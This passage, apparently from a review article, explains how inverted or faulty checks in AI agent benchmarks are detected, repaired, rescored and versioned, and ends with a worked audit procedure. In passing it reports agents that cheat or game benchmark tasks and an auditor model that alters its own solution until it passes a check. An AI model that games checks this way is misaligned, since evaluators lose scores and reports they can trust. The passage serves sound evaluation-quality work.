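The models also flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest. By the formula above, removing the flagged tasks would raise the average score by about 13 points. Here too, though, the flagged tasks could simply be hard.

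Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the flagged tests, then reran 2,186 code changes that had failed them, and 61% passed. Looser tests will always let some bad work through, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed changes passed. The difference is good evidence that many of the flags were right, although the model that loosened the tests was also one of the judges.

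An inverted test rejects correct fixes, so this question should catch it too, although the auditor would record it as too strict.

Suppose an auditor for inversions had these error rates and a benchmark had 500 tasks, 10 of them inverted. The auditor would flag about 9 of the inverted tasks and 20 of the others, for a precision of 31%. Reviewers would need to read about 29 tasks instead of 500.

### What counts as finding a fault

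An auditor can flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. Suppose it reports that the instruction for the inverted backup task doesn't specify whether the agent may leave a log. The report is accurate and the task is faulty, so a simple scoring rule would count this as a detection. But anyone who acted on the report would clarify the instruction and leave the inversion in place.

*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (2026) introduces Jongwon Park's Task Verification Bench, which gives auditors the original versions of tasks whose developers later acknowledged faults. Recall is up to 54 percentage points higher when any flag on a faulty task counts as a detection than when the auditor must identify the actual fault. By the stricter measure, GPT-5.4 working in OpenAI's Codex software found 35% to 60% of the faults in SWE-bench and two parts of Terminal-Bench.

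Park also found that when GPT-5.4 could run the benchmark's software, it tended to attribute failures to its own code instead of the benchmark. Gemini was less prone to this. The tendency would be a serious weakness with inverted checks. An auditor that solves the task correctly and sees its solution fail has strong evidence that the check is faulty, but it may treat the solution as wrong and change it until it passes.

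Measured recall also depends on who judges whether a report matches a known fault. Tu and colleagues used a language model as the judge. When they tried three different models on the BIXBench reports, the number of faults BenchGuard was judged to have found was 20, 19 or 17 out of 24, so its recall ranged from 71% to 83%.

The answer key used to score an auditor can also be wrong. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, tested whether models could find broken rules in records of simulated trading. One rule limits any holding to 35% of the portfolio. Another requires a note if the approved amount differs from the intended one. In one example, the system intends to hold 56% and approves 56%, which breaks only the limit. Changing the intended amount to 28% without adding a note makes the record break both rules.

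Xue's original answer key listed only one fault in records like the latter and left out the missing note. An auditor that correctly reported the missing note therefore lost marks for a false alarm, while one that overlooked it did not.

Xue then built a corrected test with 100 records for each of three conditions: no faults, one fault and two faults.

| Result | DeepSeek-v4-pro | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
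| Named both faults, out of 100 records with two | 78 | 23 |
| Reported a fault, out of 100 records with none | 98 | 45 |
| Precision over all 300 records | 14.9% | 19.9% |

DeepSeek-v4-pro would look like the much better auditor if judged by recall alone, but it reported faults in almost every sound record. A test of an auditor therefore needs sound tasks as well as faulty ones. These models checked trading records rather than benchmark tasks, so the rates may not carry over.

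### Where inversions disappear in the results

None of the auditors in the table below has a separate category for inverted checks, which would usually be counted under a broader one.

| Auditor | Where an inverted check would probably be counted |
|---|---|
| BenchGuard | wrong logic in the reference program, a check that tests something else, or a contradictory instruction |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | a check that doesn't match the stated objective, or a wrong answer |
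| *Veritas* | too lenient or too strict |
| Aggarwal and Hu | too strict |
| Dan and colleagues | a statement in the instruction that the tests contradict |

BenchGuard comes close to measuring how well models find checks that test the opposite of the goal. Its prompt tells the model to look for reference programs that apply the "logical opposite" of the instruction, but its results group these with wrong algorithms and wrong metrics. Its category for contradictory instructions contains only 11 of the 383 reports that the five models made on BIXBench, and some of those may not be inversions.

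Dan and colleagues come closest to a separate count. They used a model to compare each instruction with the tests and the reference solution and look for six patterns, one of which was contradiction. Contradictions were the main fault in the 15 tasks mentioned earlier, but some contradictions make a task impossible rather than inverted.

The surviving *Veritas* reports include 91 of checks that are too lenient and 29 of checks that are too strict, but the paper has no count of how often a report of each kind concerns the same point of the same task. Such pairs would be the best place to look for inversions.

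### Which inversions a model can see

A model should easily find an inversion if its prompt includes both the instruction and the check, and each states the requirement explicitly, as in the SMILES task. Short questions are especially well suited to this because there is little else to read. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the first 100 questions from GSM8K, with the answer key and several models' responses, and o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision.

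An inverted check is harder to find when its direction depends on code elsewhere. Suppose the backup check requires that only the file `ranked(files)[0]` remain. This is correct if `ranked` puts the newest file first and inverted if it puts the oldest first, but the check itself looks the same in both cases. BenchGuard's standard version loads the text files in each task's own folder, so it would miss a function in a library that all the tasks share. An auditor with a command line could open the library, but it might not. The LIBERO-PRO error was in shared code of this kind. Park's results fit this pattern, since models were more useful for faults in a task's text than for faults in the software around it.

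An auditor will also miss an inversion if it shares the author's misreading, which may happen when the auditor is the same model that wrote the task. Xue found no sign that models judged their own trading records more leniently, but a program had inserted the faults, so the experiment didn't test whether models overlook their own misunderstandings.

Even if the auditor notices the disagreement, it may misidentify the source. BenchGuard's prompt tells the model to attribute the fault to the instruction when either the instruction or the reference program could be wrong, because Tu and colleagues expect reference programs to be more complete. This makes sense when the instruction is missing details, but if the reference program and the check both reverse the goal, the auditor could recommend rewriting the instruction to match the mistake. Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve any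 repair.

Asking auditors directly about reversed requirements might help. When Xue told the auditors which rule to check, the share of target violations they found in records with two faults rose from 30% to 83% for DeepSeek-v4-pro and from 32% to 93% for GLM-5. Xue doesn't report how many false alarms this caused.

This approach could be tested on benchmark tasks by planting reversed checks among sound ones, as suggested earlier for human reviewers. Some of the reversals should be in shared functions, because an auditor that catches every explicit contradiction may still miss reversals there.

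## Should the task or the check be corrected, and what happens to old scores?

Once reviewers confirm that a check tests the opposite of its task's goal, they can change the instruction, the check or both, or drop the task. The right choice depends on what the task's author intended and which part doesn't match that intent.

| What departs from the intended goal | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
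| The instruction | Change the instruction | WAH-NL's apple and wine task, if its conditions state the real goal |
| The check | Change the check | RuleArena Tax, whose program left out the "enter zero" step |
| Both | Change both | The backup task generated from a misread recording |
| Nobody can tell | Drop the task | An OSWorld task about an "IMDB Top 30 list" |

To find out what the author intended, reviewers can ask the author or look at material that predates the task, such as a recording, a template or a project's original fix. The reference solution is weaker evidence because it may share the check's mistake. Sometimes reviewers can't determine the intent. When Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld, it could not identify the "IMDB Top 30 list" that one instruction mentions, so anyone repairing that task would have to invent a goal.

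*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) used a simple version of this test on 2,125 document-editing tasks. If a model's output was right but the check rejected it, the check was fixed. If even a perfect model could not have done what the instruction asked, the task was rewritten or deleted. The models were then run again and the process was repeated.

### Rewording an instruction to fit its check

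An inverted check in ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific software, shows the risk of changing the wrong part. The task specifies a sphere with a diameter of 2√2, so the radius is √2 and the equation is x² + y² + z² = 2. But the check used points from the sphere x² + y² + z² = 8, whose radius is 2√2. It would fail an agent that correctly halved the diameter and pass one that mistook the diameter for the radius.

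Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Science CUA*, replaced the check's test points. They could also have made the task consistent by changing "diameter" to "radius" in the instruction.

| Version of the task | Agent that halves a diameter | Agent that takes a diameter for a radius |
|---|---|---|
| Original | fail | pass |
| Instruction reworded to "radius" | pass | pass |
| Check repaired | pass | fail |

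The reworded task would be consistent with its check, but it would no longer test whether an agent knows the difference between a diameter and a radius. The author chose to give the diameter, so halving it was probably part of the task. If the author only wanted to test plotting, the change wouldn't matter.

Rewording is safer when the new instruction calls for the same skill. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, found such a case in WorkBench, a set of 690 office tasks generated from templates. Some prompts always contained "more than", even when the program had computed the answer for "less than". Suppose a prompt tells the agent to book a meeting if visits grew by more than 10%, and they grew by 15%. An agent that books the meeting fails, because the stored answer is to do nothing. Styles and Miller changed the prompts to match the answers. The prompts were at fault, because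 the templates were evidently meant to produce both wordings. The agent still has to compare the same two numbers after the change.

Another WorkBench repair did change what a task could test. Agents had to push a meeting back by two hours without letting any meeting end after 6 p.m., but the moved meeting would have ended at 6:30. Agents that refused to move it failed. Styles and Miller shortened the delay so that the meeting ends by 6 p.m. They could instead have made refusal the right answer, which would have tested whether agents notice the conflict. The shorter delay is probably closer to the original intent, since the conflict looks accidental.

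Sometimes correcting either the task or the check can work. One ScienceAgentBench task requests SMILES strings, but its check looks for drug names. Tu and colleagues suggest either making the check accept SMILES or changing the task to ask for names. The agent must find the same drugs in both versions, and only the format of its answer differs.

### Whether to edit the tests

The teams that revised SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench adopted nearly opposite policies. Dan and colleagues, who produced SWE-Bench Pro V2, corrected instructions that were at fault and dropped tasks whose tests were at fault. They did not edit tests to agree with an instruction, because they think that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. They also refused to rewrite an instruction to match a wrong test.

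The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often relaxed the test to accept any correct solution than edited the task's instructions. Buchanan and colleagues argue that adding the test's requirements to the instructions reveals part of the solution, while relaxing the test keeps the task as hard as its author intended. The company Z.ai had earlier revised the instructions for 11 of the same tasks, but the maintainers adopted Z.ai's revisions for only four of them.

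The policies may differ because SWE-Bench Pro's tests reflect what a project's developers decided, whereas Terminal-Bench's contributors wrote theirs for the benchmark. Both policies have drawbacks, since dropping tasks shrinks the benchmark and relaxing tests can allow bad work to pass.

The repair for an inverted check has to accept correct solutions and also reject the wrong ones that the old check accepted. If someone only relaxed the sphere check until it accepted the correct sphere, the wrong one would still pass. Dan and colleagues' policy avoids this problem only by removing the task.

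### Three large repairs

Dan and colleagues revised SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks in three rounds. In the first, they repaired the set-up of 40 tasks. In the second, an automated audit flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised them in batches until about 700 of the 731 passed. In the third, two further audits flagged 200 tasks, of which the team repaired 68, kept 43 unchanged and dropped 89, leaving 642. A final review also led to changes in 340 tasks, mostly to their grading files.

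The table counts each repaired or dropped task once, under the fault that its main change addressed.

| Main fault | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading set-up or environment | 228 | 19 |
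| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The team could usually repair faulty instructions, but it dropped nearly every task with inadequate tests because its engineers did not write new ones. It changed or removed 480 tasks (66%) in total. This is much higher than OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken, partly because the 66% includes many changes to scripts that ran more tests than necessary.

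Engineers corrected 55 of the flagged tasks. To test each repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new instruction, and the team kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The second engineer would probably fail if the instruction still contradicted the tests. But this trial can't detect an instruction rewritten to match an inverted test, so the only safeguard against that is the rule against fitting instructions to wrong tests.

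Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from a more automated process. One AI agent collected the task's files, records of past runs and complaints from users. A second compared the parts of the task, identified the fault and drafted a repair. A third reran the reference solution, challenged the diagnosis and checked whether the repair fixed the underlying fault or only its symptom. The agents could only propose changes, and maintainers decided which to accept.

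The maintainers revised 28 of the 89 tasks. Buchanan and colleagues report that the agents' flags had 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall against the list of revised tasks, which is consistent with 35 flags, 20 of them on revised tasks. The agents helped to produce that list, so these figures aren't an independent test. They show, however, that the maintainers rejected many flags and repaired tasks that the agents had missed.

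The researchers then ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and rankings by up to three places, but the order stayed similar (Spearman correlation of 0.958). Most of the improvement came from five tasks where the old tests had rejected valid solutions. The average pass rate on one of them, polyglot-c-py, rose from 5% to 80%. Other repairs lowered scores. In the overfull-hbox task, a broken environment had left the check without the correct text to compare outputs against, so it accepted bad ones. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

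Li and colleagues produced ScienceBoard-Verified by auditing all 169 ScienceBoard tasks, revising 37 and removing one. They attribute 15 of the revisions to unclear instructions, 12 to wrong task statements or answers, and 10 to checks that rejected valid work. Twelve of the 15 tasks with unclear instructions used TeXstudio. Their checks required the agent to save the file and make sure it compiled, but the instructions mentioned neither requirement.

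The 12 wrong statements and answers include the sphere and another likely inversion. The latter task asks for the derivative of ln(x + 1) + x² − x, but its check expected the derivative of the function with ln(x² + 1) in place of ln(x + 1). An agent that misread the function in the same way would have passed. Several others were impossible rather than inverted. One asked for a proof that one quantity is always smaller than another, although they can be equal. Changing the check could not have fixed that task, so Li and colleagues corrected the statement to "smaller than or equal to".

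Any repair can introduce a new fault. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses a study in which three language models revised questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. An automated detector found at least two writing flaws in 97% of the questions before revision and in 64% to 68% afterwards, but it also found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised questions. It's therefore sensible to repeat the test runs after every repair, including the bad ones that exposed the original fault, as Song and colleagues did with SimAudit's regression suite. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues confirmed that the reference solution passes all 642 tasks and that an empty submission fails them all. These two tests would catch most full inversions.

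### Correcting only the failures

A reviewer can also leave the benchmark unchanged and correct individual verdicts. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewers examined every failed run of GPT-5.5 under four settings. They changed a failure to a success only if the page, the screenshots or the final answer showed that the agent had met the request. This turned 47 failures into successes and raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the best setting, the number of tasks passed rose from 51 of 165 (30.9%) to 63 (38.2%).

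The reviewers did not examine the 192 runs that had passed, so their corrections could only raise scores. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the check wrongly fails 6 of these and wrongly passes 6 of the other 40.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 60 − 6 + 6 | 60 |
| Only failures corrected | 60 + 6 | 66 |
| Failures and passes corrected | 60 | 60 |

The raw score is right only because the two kinds of error happen to cancel out, so correcting just one kind makes it wrong. In general, if the check wrongly fails u runs and wrongly passes v, the raw score is off by |u − v| runs. Correcting only the wrongly failed runs leaves the score off by v, so it helps only when u is more than twice v. It would have helped in the tau2-bench review by Vaghasiya and colleagues, where 8 good runs had failed and 3 bad ones had passed.

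One-sided correction works badly for inverted checks because they can fail good runs and pass bad ones on the same task. In the twenty imagined runs of the backup task, the inverted check fails all ten good runs and passes five of the ten bad ones. The raw pass rate is 25%, and correcting only the failures raises it to 75%, although the true rate is 50%. The task would then look easier than it is, and nobody would have discovered that its check rewards losing the newest backup.

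The WebArena-Lite researchers reviewed failed runs to learn how often the check rejects a run that did what the user asked, and where real failures begin. Reviewing failures answers both questions, and they say they aren't making a leaderboard claim. They also publish the raw and corrected scores side by side, so readers can see how much the result depends on the check. But the corrected score is an upper limit on the agent's true success rate, provided the reviewers found every successful run that the check had rejected.

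*What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) uses the same one-sided design for questions about images. A language model judged only the answers that the official scoring had marked wrong, and scores on one benchmark, ST-VQA, rose by 7.5 to 10.8 points. Choosing which tasks to repair can create a similar bias. In the document-editing benchmark mentioned above, the researchers looked for faults only in tasks where every model scored below 80%, so they could have missed a check that gave most models undeserved credit.

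Studies that look for both errors that lower scores and errors that raise them often find both. *J-tau* (2026) describes a Japanese version of tau-bench with repaired tasks and scoring. Strong models scored much higher on the repaired tasks, even though models tended to do worse in Japanese on the unchanged ones. But small models such as Qwen3.5-4B lost many points once the scoring counted empty and malformed outputs as failures. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports the same pattern in tests of mathematical proof. Two models solved none of 20 unprovable problems, but after the problems were corrected, one model solved 3 and the other solved 2. In another set, where some statements were too easy to prove, repairs lowered the scores.

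### Rescoring stored outputs

If only the check has changed, researchers can apply the new check to stored outputs. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) did this in *CodeAssay* for a Python programming benchmark. They ran 1,890 programs on the tests from before and after an audit. The programs came from seven models, with two prompts per model for each of 135 tasks.

The verdict changed for 170 programs (9.0%). Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the average score barely moved, from 91.0% to 91.2%. But with the standard prompt, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. Correcting only the failures would have raised the average to about 95.6%. The models had written the programs from the repaired descriptions, so the experiment measures the effect of the new tests but not the effect of repairing the descriptions.

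If the instruction has changed, the models have to do the task again. Styles and Miller corrected the WorkBench prompts that wrongly said "more than" but left the stored answers unchanged, so rescoring an old run would still wrongly fail an agent that obeyed the old prompt. The agent's output doesn't show what it would have done with the correct prompt.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 contains both situations. In 44 runs, the old grading program could not install the hidden tests because the agent had edited one of the same files. The repaired program can grade those solutions unchanged. But in the task about listing Mac applications, the new instruction requires removing ".app" from the folder's name, so an old solution that followed the old instruction still fails. All five systems that tried the new version passed.

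The release history of *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, shows the same distinction. When its maintainers corrected the answer to one question, they rescored the stored replies of 28 models. When they changed nine questions to a multiple-choice format that forces a decision, they reran all 25 models then listed.

Rescoring an agent is harder than rescoring a program, because the check may need the final state of an environment that no longer exists. tau2-bench therefore repeats the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that this failed for four files of telecom runs, because the rescoring program did not recognise the type of agent and built the environment without the customer's tools. The recorded actions then had no effect, and the scores dropped by 59 to 82 percentage points.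 The program printed warnings about individual calls but still reported the scores as normal.

Even a rescoring that works as planned can change a ranking. When Liu applied tau2-bench's revised criteria to 800 old airline runs, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and two models swapped places. Liu recommends recording which version of the check produced each score and publishing a list of the verdicts that change. Such a list would also help find inversions, since repairing an inverted check should change verdicts in both directions on the same task.

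### Keeping versions apart

METR's Time Horizon 1.1, which updates its estimates of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, shows how much a new version of a benchmark can affect conclusions about progress. METR updated 53 of its 170 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, bringing the total to 228. It generally changed or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, agents could easily game them, or their scoring had errors. For 26 of the 53 updated tasks, it revised its estimate of how long they take a person.

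METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, in part because some of the others were no longer available. It published the old and new estimates side by side:

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is 34 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 89 times as long on the new ones. Comparing Claude's new estimate with GPT-4's old one would give a ratio of 38, which matches neither version. For models since 2023, the estimated time for the horizon to double also fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the different trend mostly to the new mix of tasks, so these changes don't measure the effect of correcting faulty checks.

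OSWorld's history is harder to follow. According to Epoch AI, a major update in July 2025 changed most of its instructions and checks, and its maintainers later changed about another 10% of the instructions. The update was named OSWorld-Verified, but many people kept calling the benchmark OSWorld. If the edits fixed tasks that had been impossible, later models would score higher without being more capable. But leaving the benchmark unchanged would have preserved the faults, and Epoch AI still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks.

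*OSWORLD 2.0* corrects faults only in a new numbered release. Each release lists the versions of its tasks, websites, code and computer images, and maintainers never edit an old release. Scores are comparable only within a release. An inverted check can therefore stay in an old release, but anyone can see which scores it affected.

To link scores from two versions of a benchmark, researchers can run some of the same models on both, as *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends. Styles and Miller did this with GPT-4, which scored 49% on the old WorkBench tasks and 57% on the corrected ones, so the corrections raised its score by 8 points. Corrections affect each model differently, so those 8 points shouldn't be added to other models' old scores. On Terminal-Bench, most scores rose after the repairs, but the two weakest agents scored lower.

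## How would one audit a whole benchmark, step by step?

Suppose a team of three wants to find the inverted checks in a benchmark of 500 command-line tasks. People wrote 300 of the tasks from scratch. A language model made the other 200 by rewriting older tasks, and the old checks stayed in place. No published procedure has exactly this aim, so the steps below combine parts of several published audits with some new steps. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

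| Step | Applied to | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the goal in one sentence, from the instruction alone | all 500 tasks | Published, adapted here |
| 2. Write down what passes, from the check's code alone | all 500 | Published for robot tasks |
| 3. Compare the two | all 500 | Published for robot tasks |
| 4. Carry out the four test runs | all 500 | Partly published; an opposite run for every task is synthesis |
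| 5. Flag tasks with suspicious score patterns | all 500, if enough models have results | Published |
| 6. Run an automated auditor | all 500 | Published |
| 7. Send the flagged tasks and a random sample of the rest to two reviewers | about 190 | Synthesis of published parts |
| 8. Settle disagreements | tasks where the reviewers differ | Published |
| 9. Repair or drop faulty tasks | confirmed faults | Published |
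| 10. Repeat the test runs | every changed task | Published |
| 11. Publish a change log | the new release | Published |

An audit starts with the steps that take the least effort. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of coding tasks, runs automated checks on every change a task's author makes, and people review only the tasks that pass. This order suits new tasks because the author can fix a failure before anyone else spends time on it. In an audit of existing tasks, however, people most need to read the failures.

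### Goals, passing conditions and test runs

The team should start with the code that all the tasks share, such as the program that loads the instructions, because one error there can affect many tasks. Buchanan and colleagues report that a manual review of 34 tasks in Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks, found two bugs in shared grading code, which affected 13 of the tasks.

For each of the 200 rewritten tasks, a person then reads only the new instruction and writes one sentence describing a good final state. The reviewers in *TerminalWorld* did the same with recordings before seeing the tasks generated from them. A model can write the sentences for the other 300 tasks. In a separate call, a model given only the check's code describes what passes. SimAudit, the auditor for robot tasks, keeps the two descriptions separate in the same way.

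One rewritten task has the instruction "The newest backup is corrupted. Delete it and keep the older ones." The goal sentence is "Monday's, Tuesday's and Wednesday's files remain, and Thursday's is gone." The check's description is "Passes if Monday's, Tuesday's and Wednesday's files are gone and Thursday's remains." For every file in the folder, the check requires the opposite of the goal.

Most disagreements will be less obvious, so the team also puts every task through the four test runs: a correct run, a do-nothing run, a partial run and an opposite run. The team derives these runs from the goal sentence and writes down the expected verdicts in advance. If a task has a numerical limit, the team adds a run with a result exactly at the limit.

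A correct run can fail for reasons other than a faulty check. Of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired in Terminal-Bench, 12 had problems because something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the benchmark's release. In such cases, the opposite run would normally fail too.

### Collecting flags

If a few dozen models have results on the benchmark, the team can look for tasks that stronger models tend to fail and weaker ones tend to pass. With only five or six models, it is probably better to skip this step.

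The automated auditor needs a clear standard for what counts as a fault. Wang and colleagues tell theirs to imagine giving the instruction, without the tests, to five competent developers. The task is faulty if the tests would reject most of their solutions, but not if it is clear and just very hard. A team running an audit can add its own question, whether a solution that does the opposite of the instruction would pass, to separate inverted checks from ones that are too strict.

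Different models can do this work, but they agree more about which tasks to flag than about why. Buchanan and colleagues compared several auditors on the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Two coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed well on the main type of fault (a kappa of 0.80). Three cheaper models agreed moderately to well on whether a task was faulty (0.55 to 0.77) but often disagreed about the cause. For faults caused by outside changes, their kappa was only 0.21 to 0.41. A cheap model may be good enough to list possibly faulty tasks, but a person should decide what is wrong with each one.

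Suppose the comparison, test runs, statistics and auditor together flag 130 of the 500 tasks, or 26%. Wang and colleagues' auditor reported major faults at about the same rate.

### When to read transcripts

Transcripts of agents' runs are another source of flags, but 500 tasks can easily produce thousands of transcripts. Three signs make a task's transcripts worth reading.

- **No run has ever passed.** Anthropic regards a pass rate of 0% over many trials of a frontier model as more often the sign of a broken task than of an incapable agent. The number of trials matters. An agent that truly succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 trials in a row (0.95²⁰), but only a 0.6% chance of failing 100.
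- **A strong model fails where weak ones pass.** This catches inverted checks that reward a common mistake, which the first sign misses because some runs pass.
- **An agent remarks that the instruction and the tests conflict.** Agents can't usually see the check, but some tasks leave test files in the environment, and some agents find other evidence. A text search can find many such remarks. The agent may be wrong, so a remark is a reason to read the task and not a verdict on it.

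The first and third signs are easy to apply to every run. To apply the second, or to look for signs nobody has thought of, the team needs a model to read transcripts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published advice on this in 2025. CAISI was looking for agents that cheat, but most of its advice also applies to finding faulty checks.

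CAISI recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewer models, which follow simple rules and flag too much. People then read the flags and refine the rules. This order suits rare faults because people review only the flagged cases, where they can discard false alarms. CAISI also warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour. It uses several reviewer models independently, since their disagreements show which rules are unclear. The models return the numbers of the relevant messages so people can find them quickly, and CAISI stores people's decisions to test later versions of the system.

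Reviewer models also need context. CAISI found that they struggled to tell from a transcript whether the run had passed, so it began giving them the result. They raised fewer false alarms when they also had the intended solution, and they did best with examples of what to flag and what to ignore.

An audit for inverted checks should give the reviewer models the goal sentence as well as the stored solution, because the solution may share the check's mistake. The models can then look for failed runs whose final state matches the goal and passing runs whose final state contradicts it.

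### Two independent reviewers

The team gives two reviewers the 130 flagged tasks and 60 drawn at random from the 370 unflagged ones. The 60 unflagged tasks show whether the earlier steps missed anything. The team shuffles the tasks and hides the flags until each reviewer has recorded a first verdict. OpenAI's engineers also judged SWE-Bench Pro tasks before seeing the automated analysis, but their audit left out unflagged tasks.

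An automated audit will probably miss some faults. In the Harbor-Index audit, the automated process flagged 14 of the 34 tasks, and people confirmed 12 of those flags. People also read the tasks it hadn't flagged, and the review found faults the process had missed, including a wrong reference answer, a check whose verdict varied between runs, and a question with two plausible answers.

The two reviewers should not see each other's verdicts until both have submitted. Liu and colleagues followed this rule when they reviewed 96 of their office tasks. The reviewers passed 84 tasks, and the other 12 were revised, seven because the wording was ambiguous and five because the reference answer missed a stated requirement.

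*DataSpace* (2026), a benchmark of 410 data-analysis tasks, used a stricter version. Two reviewers first solved each task from the question and the files alone. Each then saw the reference answer and wrote the check's settings, such as how many decimal places to compare and whether row order matters. They accepted the task only if they agreed on the answer and had written identical settings. This guards well against inversion because two people must independently translate the goal into a passing condition. It is also slow, so our team could ask its reviewers to solve only the tasks whose goal is hard to state, and to write a passing condition in plain words for the rest.

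When a task's two reviewers disagreed, *DataSpace* had them discuss the evidence and make the smallest repair that would resolve the disagreement. The same two reviewers then rechecked the task independently. They repeated this until they agreed, and removed any task they couldn't agree on.

### What a random sample can and can't show

If a share p of tasks have inverted checks, the chance that a random sample of n tasks contains at least one is

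1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 2%, reviewers need to sample 149 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one inverted task. The formula assumes a very large benchmark. If the benchmark has 500 tasks and 10 are inverted, 129 are enough, because each sound task reviewers rule out makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to be inverted.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every inverted check they read. If they recognise only a share s, the chance of finding one becomes

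1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ.

With s = 0.5, the required sample doubles to 299 tasks. The team can estimate s with planted reversals, as suggested earlier.

Suppose the reviewers find no inverted checks in the sample of 60 unflagged tasks. A rate of 5%, or about 18 of the 370 unflagged tasks, would produce this result about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so the sample can't rule out rates much below that. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that inverted checks aren't widespread in the unflagged group, but weak evidence that there are none.

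Sampling finds more inverted checks when it targets the tasks most likely to have them. Suppose that 8 of the 10 inverted checks are among the 200 rewritten tasks, a rate of 4%. A sample of 60 tasks has a 70% chance of including at least one inverted check if it is drawn from the whole benchmark, and a 91% chance if it is drawn from the rewritten tasks. But the second sample would contain only 2.4 of the 8 on average, so to find nearly all of them by reading, the team would have to read nearly all the rewritten tasks.

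For faults this rare, it seems best to run quick tests on every task and have people read mainly the rewritten tasks and those the tests flag. The random sample is mainly for measuring how well the quick tests worked. If the sample contains an inverted check, the team should find the cause and search the whole benchmark for it, since the same rewriting prompt or shared function may have affected other tasks.

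### The audit record

Each reviewed task gets a record. For each fault, Wang and colleagues' auditor stores the type and severity, a claim, why it matters, the files that support it and a suggested fix. A record for finding inversions also needs the goal, the passing condition and the verdicts of the test runs, because an inversion is a disagreement between them. The following is a complete record for the task with the corrupted backup.

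| Field | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | backup-017, rewritten by a model | backup-017 |
| Goal | Thursday's file is gone and the three older files remain | the same |
| Check passes if | the three older files are gone and Thursday's remains | Thursday's file is gone and the three older files remain |
| Correct run: deletes Thursday's file | expected pass, observed **fail** | expected pass, observed pass |
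| Do-nothing run | expected fail, observed fail | expected fail, observed fail |
| Partial run: also deletes Wednesday's file | expected fail, observed fail | expected fail, observed fail |
| Opposite run: deletes the three older files | expected fail, observed **pass** | expected fail, observed fail |
| Example outcome | a folder holding only the corrupted file passes | the same folder fails |
| Defect type | inverted; the check belongs to the original task | none found |
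| Decision | repair the check and replace the reference solution | release |
| Reviewers | A and B, independently | A and B; C solved the task without seeing the check |

The comparison in step 3 flagged this task, and the test runs confirmed the fault. The stored reference solution did not reveal it. That solution came from the original task and deleted the three older files, just as the opposite run did, so it passed.

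The reviewers agreed that the check was inverted but disagreed about how to repair it. Reviewer A wanted to restore the old instruction, which matched the check and the reference solution. Reviewer B wanted to change the check. They chose to change the check after considering why the task existed. The team had commissioned the rewrites to find out whether agents notice when a familiar job has an unusual requirement, and restoring the old instruction would have removed that requirement.

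Reviewer C then read only the instruction and solved the task, and the solution passed. Dan and colleagues used a blind trial like this for repaired instructions, and it works equally well for repaired checks. The team then repeated all four runs and added them to the benchmark's permanent tests.

### Publishing the changes

The repaired tasks go into a numbered release. Buchanan and colleagues recommend fixing the exact version of every task with a digest, a short code computed from the task's files that changes if anyone edits them. They also recommend a public record of what changed. An entry for the backup task could read:

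> **1.1, backup-017** The check used to require the corrupted backup to remain. It now requires the corrupted backup to be gone and the older backups to remain. Of 60 stored runs, 41 changed from fail to pass and 7 from pass to fail.

The numbers are invented, but a real entry should report changes in both directions, since correcting only the failures would leave undeserved passes in the scores. Because this task's instruction stayed the same, the team can rescore old runs if it stored their final states. Publishing the transcripts also helps. According to CAISI, after a loophole was found in SWE-bench's tasks, people could use the public run logs to work out how much it had affected the leaderboard.

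UIUC Kang Lab's checklist includes other useful items to report, such as the score of an agent that does nothing, the steps taken to find and correct flaws, and an estimate of the effect of remaining flaws. For our benchmark, that estimate would include the result for the 60 unflagged tasks.

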